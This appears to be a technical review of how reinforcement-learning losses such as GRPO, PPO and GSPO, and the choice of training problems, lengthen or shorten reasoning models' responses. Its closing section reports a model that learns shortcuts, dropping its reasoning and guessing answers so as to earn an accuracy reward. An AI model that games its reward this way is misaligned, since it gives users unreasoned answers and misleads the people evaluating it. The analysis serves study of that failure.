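The two correct responses contribute about +1,386 and the six wrong ones about −3,464, so responses get shorter.

GRPO's per-response averaging divides each contribution by the length of the response, which changes the sum to

Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ(1 − 2/Lᵢ) = −2 Σᵢ Aᵢ/Lᵢ

For the same group, this is −2 × (2 × 1.73/400 − 6 × 0.58/1,000) ≈ −0.0104. This is still negative, so responses shorten under either kind of averaging. The contributions of the ordinary tokens now almost cancel, and the remainder comes from the end tokens, which carry more weight in short responses.

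The two sums don't always have the same sign. The table gives four groups with two correct and six wrong responses:

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Equal weight per token | Averaged within each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400 tokens | 6 of 1,000 | −2,078 (shorter) | −0.0104 (shorter) |
| 2 of 400 | 5 of 1,188 and 1 of 60 | −2,078 (shorter) | +0.0068 (longer) |
| 2 of 1,000 | 3 of 500 and 3 of 1,500 | 0 | +0.0023 (longer) |
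| 1 of 500 and 1 of 1,500 | 6 of 1,000 | 0 | −0.0023 (shorter) |

In the second group, wrong responses still average 1,000 tokens, but one of them ends after 60. GRPO penalises each token of this response so heavily that the group as a whole now favours longer responses. In the third group, correct and wrong responses have the same average length, so length does not predict correctness. GRPO still lengthens responses, because it penalises the tokens of short wrong responses more than those of long ones. Liu and colleagues describe this bias, and the fourth group shows the opposite bias among correct responses. The two biases cancel if correct and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths.

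The size of Φ means less than its sign, because the counting treats a push on an ordinary token as equal to a push on an end token. An ordinary token usually competes with stopping only slightly. A simple model gives a check on this. Suppose a model stops after each token with the same probability h, so its average length is 1/h. Raising h makes a response of length L more likely if it is shorter than average and less likely if it is longer, in proportion to 1 − hL. Multiplying this by each response's weight and advantage gives a net push toward stopping of

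- −h Σᵢ AᵢLᵢ with equal weight per token
- Σᵢ Aᵢ/Lᵢ with averaging within each response

The signs match the table in every case, but the sizes don't. For the first group, with each loss divided as its formula requires, the pressure under DAPO is about 235 times as strong as under GRPO by Han and colleagues' count, but a little over half as strong in the stopping model. The rule can therefore predict the direction of a change in length, but not its speed.

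The stopping model also casts doubt on a correction in *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on models for legal reasoning. *LegalOne* argues that DAPO's baseline, the mean reward of the responses, punishes long wrong answers too heavily and rewards long correct ones too generously, so it uses an average that weights each reward by the length of its response. In the first group, this lowers the baseline from 0.25 to 0.12. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a wrong response changes from −0.25 to −0.12 and that of a correct one from +0.75 to +0.88. The advantages now add up to zero over all tokens but no longer over the end tokens, and the correct responses, which are short, get a stronger push to stop. In the stopping model, with h set to match the group's average length of 850, the net push is 1.06 with either baseline, so the new baseline moves the length pressure to different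 tokens without reducing it.

### Are correct responses shorter?

Fatemi and colleagues measured the lengths that the rule needs, for two reasoning models and two models that write short solutions. The figures are average tokens per response:

| Model | MATH-500, correct | MATH-500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
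| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

Correct responses were shorter than wrong ones in every comparison, though the gap was small for Phi-4 on science and engineering questions (383 tokens against 406). If the same held within each group, training with equal token weights would shorten the responses of all four models. The pressure towards shorter responses would be greatest for the distilled models, whose wrong responses on MATH-500 were more than three times as long as their correct ones. This fits the shortening of responses in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which was trained from the first model in the table.

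However, these averages combine many problems, while GRPO only compares responses to the same problem. Hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so wrong responses can be longer overall even if correct ones are longer on every single problem:

| Problem | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Net lengthening pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 of 600 tokens | 1 of 500 | +265 |
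| Hard | 1 of 3,300 | 7 of 3,000 | +794 |
| Both together | Average of 938 | Average of 2,688 | +1,058 |

Here the combined averages suggest strong shortening, but both groups push toward longer responses. Applying the rule properly requires comparing correct and wrong responses within each group that contains both.

Han and colleagues trained with equal token weights and no KL penalty, and responses to mathematics problems gradually grew longer under GRPO. By their rule, that should happen only if correct responses in mixed groups were usually longer than incorrect ones, the opposite of the pattern in Fatemi and colleagues' averages. Han and colleagues' training plots show overall length, which isn't enough to check whether correct responses were longer.

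The rule doesn't account for responses cut off at the token limit, which have no end token, but these also add to the pressure to shorten. They may explain part of the gap in the table above, because the distilled models' wrong responses are long enough to include many that were cut off.

### PPO and the value of the loss

Fatemi and colleagues attribute growth in response length to the loss itself, without relying on any difference between correct and wrong responses. Their main theorem concerns PPO. Suppose a response gets its only reward, r, at the end, and let R be r minus the value PPO's second network predicted just before the last token. The last token's advantage is R. If the network's predictions change little from one token to the next, the token d places before the end has an advantage of approximately λᵈR.

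With λ at 0.95, the token 20 places before the end gets 36% of R, and the one 100 places before gets 0.6%. Over a long response, the advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R. PPO implementations usually average this over the T tokens, so

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

For a failed response with R = −0.5, the average loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a successful response with R = +1, it is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. Since training lowers the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when they fail and shorter ones when they succeed. At λ = 1, by contrast, every token gets an advantage of about R, so the average loss is about −R and its main term does not depend on length.

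To test this, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in many attempts. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and they limited the context to 20,000 tokens. During training, responses became longer and the loss fell. They take this as direct evidence that minimising the loss makes responses longer.

The correlation between longer responses and lower loss doesn't show that the loss function favours long responses, because a lower loss doesn't by itself create a gradient toward length. The algorithm samples the responses before it computes an update, so the response length T is already fixed, and the update can only change the probabilities of the tokens in those responses. Dividing by T weakens the push away from the tokens in a long incorrect response, but doesn't turn it into a push toward length.

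The loss could also have fallen because the network got better at predicting the reward. When the advantages are added up, the changes in its predictions largely cancel, leaving a total of about (r − V₀)/(1 − λ), where V₀ is the network's prediction at the start of the response. If the reward is always −0.5, the network gradually learns to predict −0.5, and the loss then approaches zero at any response length. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the prediction stays between zero and the reward, which would keep the loss positive, but the loss would still shrink as the prediction got closer to the reward.

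Their conclusion about direction may still be right, for a different reason. With λ below 1, most of the penalty for a failure goes to the last few dozen tokens, and the end token gets the most. Suppose the stopping model has an average length of 1,000 tokens and a response of that length fails. The end token pushes the stopping probability by about R, while the 999 earlier tokens together push it the other way by only about 0.02R. The net push is 0.98R, and because R is negative, the model becomes less likely to stop. After a success, R is positive and the model becomes more likely to stop. At λ = 1, the earlier tokens count fully and the two pushes cancel. PPO with λ below 1 can therefore lengthen responses after failures and shorten them after successes.

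A second theorem extends the claim to GRPO. The loss falls when the end token becomes less likely if the advantage is negative, or more likely if it is positive. Fatemi and colleagues treat a negative advantage as sufficient to encourage longer responses, but their proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed. GRPO gives those tokens the same advantage as the end token, so it also makes the ordinary tokens of a failed response less likely, which raises the chance of stopping earlier. With equal token weights, making a failed response less likely lengthens responses in the stopping model only if the failed response was shorter than average, and shortens them if it was longer.

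Fatemi and colleagues' third theorem compares two correct responses that begin with different tokens. Under similar conditions, the first token of the shorter response is reinforced more strongly, by roughly the ratio of the two lengths. Liu and colleagues had already argued this about correct responses, but Fatemi and colleagues criticise their argument for considering only the division by length, because a longer response also has more terms in its sum. The extra terms affect the total but not the weight of a single token, and Fatemi and colleagues' own theorem depends on the same division. They also calculate that removing the division could make the loss between 1,000 and 30,000 times larger. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

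GRPO shortened responses to problems the model couldn't solve, whereas PPO had lengthened them. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same distilled model with GRPO on four such problems, where every reward was 0 and only the KL term acted. The model normally writes thousands of tokens, but its shortest response quickly fell to fewer than 80. The plot doesn't show the average length.

They suggest that short responses have a lower loss because they build up a smaller KL penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model identical to its reference model has a KL penalty of zero at any length, and GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of a response. Something else must have moved the model away from its reference first, perhaps numerical errors that the optimiser amplified. The result still shows that responses can become shorter during training without a length term or any signal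 from the rewards. In a larger training set, problems that the model solves only some of the time would normally outweigh this effect. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on eight problems from MATH, the model learned to solve all of them, the advantages again fell to zero, and progress stalled. They used PPO for their experiments on shortening responses with eight problems.

### How clipping can shorten responses

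Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO designed to make training more stable. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Meituan, compares the two algorithms on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, changing only the loss. Response length increased under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

Both runs used the same reward, which combined accuracy, format and a penalty for responses close to the token limit. The difference between them must therefore come from the loss, although neither run rewarded correctness alone.

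GRPO compares the new and old probability of each token separately. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

s = (new probability of the response / old probability of the response)^(1/L)

The exponent 1/L brings back the division by length. At the first update after sampling, all ratios are 1 and GSPO's gradient is the same as GRPO's. The division by length can't by itself explain why the two runs went in opposite directions.

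The paper attributes the shrinking responses to clipping. In GSPO, all of a response's tokens stop contributing to the update when the response's ratio leaves the allowed range, whereas GRPO drops only the individual tokens whose ratios leave it. A correct response stopped contributing once its ratio rose above 1.0025, and a wrong one once its ratio fell below 0.998. Wrong responses therefore had slightly less room, so more of them dropped out and correct responses came to dominate the update. Since dividing by length favours short responses among the correct ones, the model's responses kept getting shorter.

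For example, suppose a group has two correct responses, of 500 and 1,500 tokens, and six wrong ones, three of each length. Under the stopping model, this group has no net effect on length, because the preference for short correct responses balances the preference for long wrong ones. Now suppose clipping removes two wrong responses, one of each length. The correct responses still contribute +0.0012 toward stopping, but the wrong ones contribute only −0.0008, so the group now favours shorter responses.

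The proposed fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. All unclipped tokens then have nearly equal weight, as in Dr. GRPO. In the example, the two remaining groups of responses contribute zero each, so removing some wrong responses no longer changes the length. Models trained with LUSPO did write more:

| Model | Tokens with GSPO | Tokens with LUSPO | AIME 2024 with GSPO | AIME 2024 with LUSPO |
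|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On the vision-language model, LUSPO prevented the collapse in response length and averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. This is good evidence that restoring the weight of long responses prevents the collapse. The evidence for the clipping explanation is weaker because the paper shows length curves but does not report how many correct and wrong responses training ignored.

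The choice of problems could override the effect of the loss. When the Meituan team added DAPO's competition problems to the training data, responses grew under GSPO instead of collapsing. LUSPO still produced longer responses than GSPO on the combined data and had a better average score, 45.9% against 43.6%.

Changing the loss can also shorten responses without altering the averaging or the clipping. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, studied looped language models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. GRPO's loss uses only the token probabilities from the last pass, while their method, RLTT, uses a weighted combination of those from every pass. RLTT keeps GRPO's averaging within each response and rewards only a correct final answer, but it produced substantially shorter responses than GRPO.

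Williams and Tureci think the model learned to settle on a correct line of reasoning in fewer tokens. Accuracy was also higher, by an average of 10.9 points across four mathematics benchmarks for the larger of their two models. Some of that gap may come from the 3,072-token limit in the harder tests, which GRPO's longer solutions are more likely to reach before they finish. The result applies to an unusual kind of model, but the averaging in the formulas above is not enough to predict it.

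### Where the derivations agree

In the derivations, dividing each response's loss by its length favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues derive this from the token weights, Fatemi and colleagues' third theorem confirms it for correct responses, and the LUSPO paper finds the same bias in GSPO. Giving all tokens equal weight removes both preferences.

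They also imply that neither preference determines how the average length changes. In GRPO, the two work against each other, and the outcome depends on the lengths in each group and on whether anything, such as clipping, removes one kind of response more often than the other. In PPO with λ below 1, the outcome depends on how often the model fails, because failures discourage stopping and successes encourage it.

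Response length can still change when the loss weights all tokens equally. Training lengthens responses if the correct ones in a group tend to be longer and shortens them if the correct ones tend to be shorter, even when the reward depends only on correctness. This results from maximising the expected reward, not from a flaw in the loss.

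## Can easy training problems make a model concise without a penalty?

If training lengthens responses whenever the correct ones in a group tend to be longer, then the choice of problems should give some control over length. Bounhar and colleagues kept moderately easy problems that many pipelines discard, and Fatemi and colleagues further trained a finished reasoning model on only eight problems. Both teams report that responses became about half as long, although neither included length in the reward.

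### Keeping the easy problems

Bounhar and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model that wrote about 21,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME. They trained it using GRPO with groups of 16 responses, gave a reward of 1 for a boxed answer that exactly matched the reference, and capped responses at 16,384 tokens.

To choose the problems, they sampled 16 responses to each candidate. The model solved many problems every time and many others never, with relatively few in between. They removed the problems it always solved but kept those it never solved, because a few turned out to be solvable with a limit of 42,000 tokens. They also deliberately included a high proportion of moderately easy problems, which the model usually but not always solves.

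Training had two stages, both with the same token limit. The sizes of the training sets come from MBZUAI's *Frugal-Thinking*, the project's code release.

- Stage 1 used 14,200 problems, weighted toward moderately easy ones, for 1,050 steps.
- Stage 2 used 14,500 harder problems for 255 steps, beginning with the more solvable ones. In each branch of mathematics, the team kept only the difficulty levels from the point where the model's success rate dropped below 75%.

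They then tested the model with a limit of 42,000 tokens. Each cell gives the value before training, after stage 1 and after stage 2:

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3 → 60.0 → 70.0 | 21,090 → 10,604 → 9,368 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 4.6 → 35.8 → 47.4 | 29,642 → 12,380 → 11,612 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6 → 95.0 → 95.2 | 5,466 → 3,575 → 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus (reworded school problems) | 89.1 → 89.2 → 89.0 | 1,792 → 2,124 → 1,893 |
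| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 67.2 → 63.6 → 70.2 | 8,882 → 6,926 → 6,290 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 38.6 → 39.9 → 39.5 | 2,074 → 2,013 → 1,950 |
| Average | 61.7 → 63.9 → 68.6 | 11,491 → 6,270 → 5,712 |

Average response length fell by half, and about 86% of the reduction came from the two hardest tests, AIME and Omni-MATH-Hard. On GSM-Plus, the easiest mathematics test judged by response length, responses grew by 19% in stage 1 and were 6% longer at the end of training than before it. So training on easier problems didn't simply teach the model to answer easy questions briefly.

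The original model solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems, the model after stage 1 solved 18, and the final model solved 21. The one-problem difference between the original and final models means very little. The drop on MATH-500 is 12 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### The gain in average accuracy

Average accuracy rose by 6.8 points, but all of the gain came from Omni-MATH-Hard. On the other five tests, the average fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. It was 69.6% after stage 1.

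The untrained Qwen model's starting score of 4.6% on Omni-MATH-Hard is oddly low. SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model that solved only 30% of the AIME problems, scored 35.3% on the same test. Truncation probably explains part of the gap, since the Qwen model's responses averaged 29,642 tokens and many must have hit the 42,000-token limit. But with that average, at most 71% of the responses can have hit the limit, so at least 29% finished, yet only 4.6% were marked correct. The language model that graded the test may have handled very long responses badly.

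The safer reading is that the model kept roughly the same accuracy at half the length, which would still be useful, particularly under a tight token budget. With 8,000 or 16,000 tokens per problem, the trained models did well on the hard tests, while the untrained one needed 32,000 or more to reach its best scores.

### The larger model

A later version of the work adds Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which has 30 billion parameters. Bounhar's *Frugal-Thinking-4B* reports that this model's average solution length fell from 9,946 tokens to 9,537 after stage 1 and 7,326 after stage 2, a total reduction of 26%. These figures don't support the claim on Bounhar and colleagues' project page that both models' solutions are nearly twice as short.

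It is possible to work out the lengths on each test from another published number, the efficiency-adjusted accuracy. This score is

accuracy × e^(−3x), with x = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L is a model's average length on the test, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest averages among the models in the comparison. The lengths for the smaller model supply the scale, and solving for L gives these values for the larger one:

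| Test | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 17,900 | 17,200 | 12,500 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 27,000 | 25,200 | 16,200 |
| MATH-500 | 5,100 | 4,400 | 3,600 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7,200 | 7,700 | 8,100 |
| GSM-Plus | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| IFEval | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

Even on AIME, responses shrank by about 30%, not half, and on GSM-Plus they grew by about 65%. This growth resembles the "length shift" that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe in *Anti-Length Shift*, in which models trained with RLVR write more and more unnecessary reasoning.

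The larger model's AIME score dipped from 86.7% to 83.3%, then returned to 86.7%. Its GPQA Diamond score fell from 70.7% to 65.7%. Its average accuracy across all six tests rose by 5.6 points, again because of Omni-MATH-Hard, where its score rose from 8.1% to 46.2%. Its average on the other five tests fell by 0.9 points.

The efficiency-adjusted scores need careful interpretation because they depend on which models are in the table. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 8.3 in the paper and 32.4 in the later table, even though its accuracy and response lengths were identical. The score changed because the later table added two models, one of which wrote very long responses.

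Stage 1, which used easy problems, shortened the larger model's responses by only 4%. Stage 2, which used problems chosen for their difficulty, shortened them by a further 23%. If easy problems were the main cause of brevity, we would expect the larger reduction in Stage 1.

### Easy problems or the token limit?

Bounhar and colleagues call their result "emergent brevity for free", although the token limit was also pushing response length down. At first, the limit cut off more than 15% of the smaller model's responses.

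Before training, the model scored about 33% on AIME with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 73% with 42,000. During stage 1, its score under the 16,000-token limit rose to about 70%. Since that is close to what it already scored with 42,000 tokens, the model may mostly have learned to finish within the limit. The paper instead presents the gain as evidence that brevity and reasoning improve together.

Separating the two causes would require a run with the same 16,000-token limit but without the easy problems, and the team does not report one. Stage 2 comes closest. Responses kept getting shorter during that stage, but it started from a model already trained on the easy problems.

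Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard problems more directly in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but a correct answer earned a reward only if the response was no longer than 4,000 tokens. They divided the problems by the model's success rate over eight responses and trained separately on the easy ones (above 50%), the hard ones (50% or below) and the full set.

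On the easy problems, length fell smoothly to the target, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about the same as with the full set, or slightly better. On the hard problems, length collapsed, and accuracy on other competition problems fell too. Wu and colleagues think the model found too few correct solutions to learn from, so the length restriction became the main influence.

This suggests that easy problems play a different role: they provide a steady supply of correct responses, which keeps the model reasoning while its responses get shorter. Leaving them out didn't make the responses longer, since the length restriction shortened them either way. The comparison is a limited test of Bounhar and colleagues' claim because the model is smaller, 4,000 tokens is a far tighter restriction than 16,000, and the reward contained a length threshold.

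Wu and colleagues also tried the simpler setup used by Bounhar and colleagues, which has a token limit but no separate length target. Stopping all responses at 4,000 tokens gave a better balance of length and accuracy than letting them run to 16,000 and withholding the reward from the long ones. In general, they recommend using easier problems and, if there is enough computing power, larger groups. In their runs, models trained with groups of 24 became concise faster than those trained with groups of 8, because a larger group is more likely to contain a short correct response, but all group sizes led to a similar final length.

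They then applied their advice to seven Qwen3 models, including the two that Bounhar and colleagues had trained. It is the nearest thing to an independent replication so far. These are the results on the 2025 AIME, with accuracy averaged over eight responses per problem:

| Model | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
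| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 84.2% → 86.3% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 17,300 → 14,800 |

Accuracy held up in both cases. Responses shortened by 23% and 14%, much less than the 56% and 30% that Bounhar and colleagues reached on the same exam. These runs lasted 200 and 120 steps, far fewer than theirs, so the models may not have finished adapting. Across the seven models, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose for two, stayed the same for two and fell for three.

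When few responses reach the length limit, easy problems may also shorten them, as they did for Qwen-2.5-7B in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, though with lower accuracy.

### Why would easy problems shorten responses?

Bounhar and colleagues give one explanation for why models become verbose and another for why easy problems prevent it.

The explanation for verbosity relies on entropy, which here measures how uncertain the final answer still is, given the text so far. In symbols,

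H(Y | X, Z_{t+1}) ≤ H(Y | X, Z_t)

where X is the problem, Y is the answer and Z_t is the first t tokens of the response. On average, another token can only reduce the uncertainty, even if the token is meaningless. They argue that this gives a model an incentive to write more before it commits to an answer.

The inequality is right, but it is about which answer the model will give, whereas the reward depends on whether that answer is correct. A model that makes a mistake in its first line can be almost certain of a wrong answer. The inequality doesn't favour long responses either. By the end of any response, whether it is 500 tokens long or 15,000, the answer is settled and the entropy is zero.

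A model can become more certain but less accurate. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, report that a length penalty quickly makes a model's choice of tokens more predictable. They argue that the model then explores too few approaches to solve hard problems.

A problem with success rate p contributes p to the expected reward, so when most training problems are easy, most of the reward comes from short solutions. Bounhar and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from these solutions, which would explain its brevity.

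GRPO, however, learns from differences in reward within a group, not from the total reward. Suppose a model solves one problem 95% of the time and another 50% of the time. With 16 responses per group, 44% of the easier problem's groups are entirely correct and provide no learning signal. The group's standard deviation, which Bay and Yearick identified as the size of the update, averages about 0.16 for the easier problem and 0.48 for the harder one. The model therefore earns almost twice the reward on the easier problem, but its updates are only about a third as large.

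The model learns from an easy problem only when at least one response fails. If 15 of the 16 responses are correct, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. The 15 successes together balance the one failure, so the effect on length depends on how long the failed response was.

The table applies Han and colleagues' rule for equal token weights to four such groups. The lengths are invented, apart from the limit of 16,384 tokens:

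| Problem | Correct responses | Wrong responses | Net lengthening pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 of 6,000 tokens | 1 that hit the limit | −40,200 (shorter) |
| Easy | 15 of 6,000 | 1 of 3,000 | +11,600 (longer) |
| Hard | 1 of 12,000 | 15 that hit the limit | −17,000 (shorter) |
| Hard | 1 of 12,000 | 15 of 9,000 | +11,600 (longer) |

GRPO's averaging within each response gives the same signs. Training on an easy problem shortens responses if the model occasionally fails by checking its work until it reaches the length limit, but lengthens them if the occasional failure is a mistake in a short response. A hard problem can also shorten responses if the model usually runs into the limit but sometimes finishes before it.

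This explanation fits the results better than the one based on expected reward. Bounhar and colleagues found that responses were longer on problems with lower success rates, so the responses that hit the limit probably came mostly from the harder problems. Hard problems that the model occasionally finished in time may therefore have caused much of the shortening. That would help explain why the larger model's responses shortened mainly in stage 2. Checking this would require the share of unfinished responses at each difficulty level, which the team doesn't report. They acknowledge that they observed the brevity but didn't explain it theoretically.

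### Training on eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases. In the first, the model trains on hard problems to improve its reasoning, and its responses are likely to get longer because it fails so often. In the second, it trains on problems it solves at least occasionally, which should make it concise. They treat an existing reasoning model as having already completed the first phase.

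For the second phase, they used eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models with PPO, sampling eight responses to each problem at a time:

| Test | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
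| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |
| Average | 57.0 → 58.4 | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 5,249 → 3,149 |

Training on eight problems shortened responses to thousands of other questions by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Concise writing seems to be a general habit that a model can learn from very few examples.

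Both models did slightly worse on all three mathematics tests, by an average of 2.3 points for the smaller and 1.8 for the larger. Their overall accuracy rose only because of gains on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. They may have improved there mainly by learning to finish and box a choice, since training penalised a response without a boxed answer twice as heavily as a wrong boxed answer. The team picked the versions of each model with the shortest responses and reasonable accuracy, and notes that other versions were more accurate.

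Training made a clearer difference when the model always chose its most likely token instead of drawing tokens at random. With this setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 70% to 81% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. Fatemi and colleagues describe endless repetition as one way long responses fail. If training reduced this repetition, that could explain both the higher scores and some of the saved tokens.

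Unlike Bounhar and colleagues, this team varied the difficulty of the problems. PPO had lengthened the smaller model's responses when the model trained on problems it never solved, but shortened them here, where the model could solve the problems. This supports the team's view that training on solvable problems encourages shorter responses, and it fits how PPO with λ below 1 treats the end token. The effect may not carry over to GRPO, which gives that token no special weight.

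They also trained on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, on which the model's average success rates were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In all three sets, responses got shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. None of these problems was easy in Bounhar and colleagues' sense. For responses to get shorter, it was evidently enough that the model could sometimes solve the problems and improved with training.

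A model can learn the answers to eight particular problems even if it keeps writing new responses during training instead of copying fixed ones. Fatemi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that training this way avoids overfitting. The change in length carried over to other tests, but the small losses in mathematics are consistent with mild overfitting.

A tiny training set can also produce large gains in accuracy if the model hasn't been through reinforcement learning. Training on four problems from MATH raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 33.5% to 63.1% on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-7B from 54.3% to 70.2%. A model can hardly learn that much mathematics from four problems, and Qwen models respond strongly to prompts and uninformative rewards, so most of the gain probably comes from the model learning to use methods and a format it already had.

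### Choosing the difficulty

The problem difficulty that is best for brevity may not be best for accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines how difficulty affects accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The study sorted problems into easy (the model solved them in all eight trial responses), medium (in some) and hard (in none), and trained on each set with GRPO. Medium problems improved accuracy most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full set, so the hard problems did some harm.

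The study also examined the trained models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Training on easy problems shortened responses and strengthened features linked to direct calculation and concise answers, but it also weakened features linked to deliberation. Training on medium problems strengthened features that respond to checking a result and drawing a conclusion. The feature labels are interpretations, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it offers a plausible reason why a model trained only on easy problems might lose some of its ability on hard ones.

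The study also trained on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each set, and found similar results. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other questions, while the effect of hard ones ranged from clear improvement to severe damage. In some of the damaging cases, the model had reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as writing only a boxed number for a geometry problem.

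These results suggest that to get shorter responses, it is better to train a model first on problems it solves often but not always, then on harder ones it can still solve. The second stage matters because the first can reduce accuracy. After the easier problems, Bounhar and colleagues' smaller model solved four fewer AIME problems than before, and after the harder ones it had regained three of the four while writing slightly less. Both stages used the same token limit, so a team that chose problems the same way but set a looser limit might see much less shortening.

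## When is a shorter response a shortcut instead of efficient reasoning?

A model can shorten its responses by leaving out unnecessary text or by no longer working out the problem. An accuracy reward treats the two alike. The models that Fatemi and colleagues trained on eight problems wrote about half as much and kept most of their accuracy, so most of the missing text was probably unnecessary. In other experiments, responses shrank to little more than an answer. A *length collapse* is a fall in length in which the model stops writing out its reasoning. A *shortcut* is a way of earning the reward without the reasoning that the task's designers wanted.

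### When reasoning earns nothing extra

Suppose responses with written reasoning are correct with probability s, and responses that give an answer straight away are correct with probability g. If s is clearly higher than g, the accuracy reward makes reasoning more common. If the two are about equal, the reward doesn't favour either kind of response, so a token limit or some other pressure can remove the reasoning. If g is higher, the reward favours dropping the reasoning.

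Guessing can be more accurate than the proper method when the answer falls in a narrow range and the method takes many steps. Consider the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest set of numbers in a list that increase when read in their original order. For five different numbers in random order, this length is 3 in 61 of the 120 possible orders, so always answering 3 is right about half the time. For 16 numbers, a standard method compares each number with every earlier one, which takes 120 comparisons. A model that gets each comparison right 99% of the time gets all 120 right only about 30% of the time.

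Now suppose that in a group of eight responses, four use reasoning and have a 30% chance of being correct, while four use a rule of thumb and have a 50% chance. On average, 1.2 of the reasoned responses and 2 of the rule-of-thumb responses are correct. The rule of thumb then accounts for 63% of the correct responses but only 42% of the wrong ones, so training makes it more common. This is hard to undo because once the model stops reasoning, its groups contain no reasoned responses to reward, even if reasoning would have become more accurate with further training.

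### Two puzzles with checkable solutions

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this subsequence problem and on activity scheduling. In activity scheduling, the model gets a table of start and end times and has to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The simple method of sorting the activities by end time, then going down the list and taking each one that fits, always works.

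For both puzzles, the model had to give a number and the rows that produce it. In a table with the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the correct response names rows 3, 4 and 5 and gives the length 3. Counting the longest unbroken rise also gives 3 here, but it gives 2 for the values 100, 500, 200 and 300, where the right answer is 3 (100, 200, 300). Checking only the number can't distinguish the two methods when they give the same answer. Alam and Rastogi used only tables with a single best solution, so they could check the rows as well.

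The experiment used 2,000 generated tables for each puzzle, with 5 to 16 rows and different table sizes for training and testing. Training ran for 120 GRPO updates, with groups of eight and no KL term. The evaluation then used 256 sampled responses per test problem.

On activity scheduling, rewarding only the number improved the rows as well. With majority voting, the share of problems with the right number rose from about 24% to 68%, and the share with the right rows rose from 0.4% to 34%.

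On the subsequence problem, the same reward caused a length collapse. Within a few updates the model dropped its chain of thought and wrote only short final answers. Its majority vote on the number was better than the untrained model's, but it rarely found the right rows.

Alam and Rastogi then changed the reward to 0.9 for a correct number plus 0.1 for a layout with reasoning tags. This kept responses near their original length. Under GRPO, even a bonus of 0.1 has a strong effect when a group's numbers are all correct or all wrong. Alam and Rastogi also raised the token limit from 2,048 to 7,680 for this run, which may have helped keep responses long.

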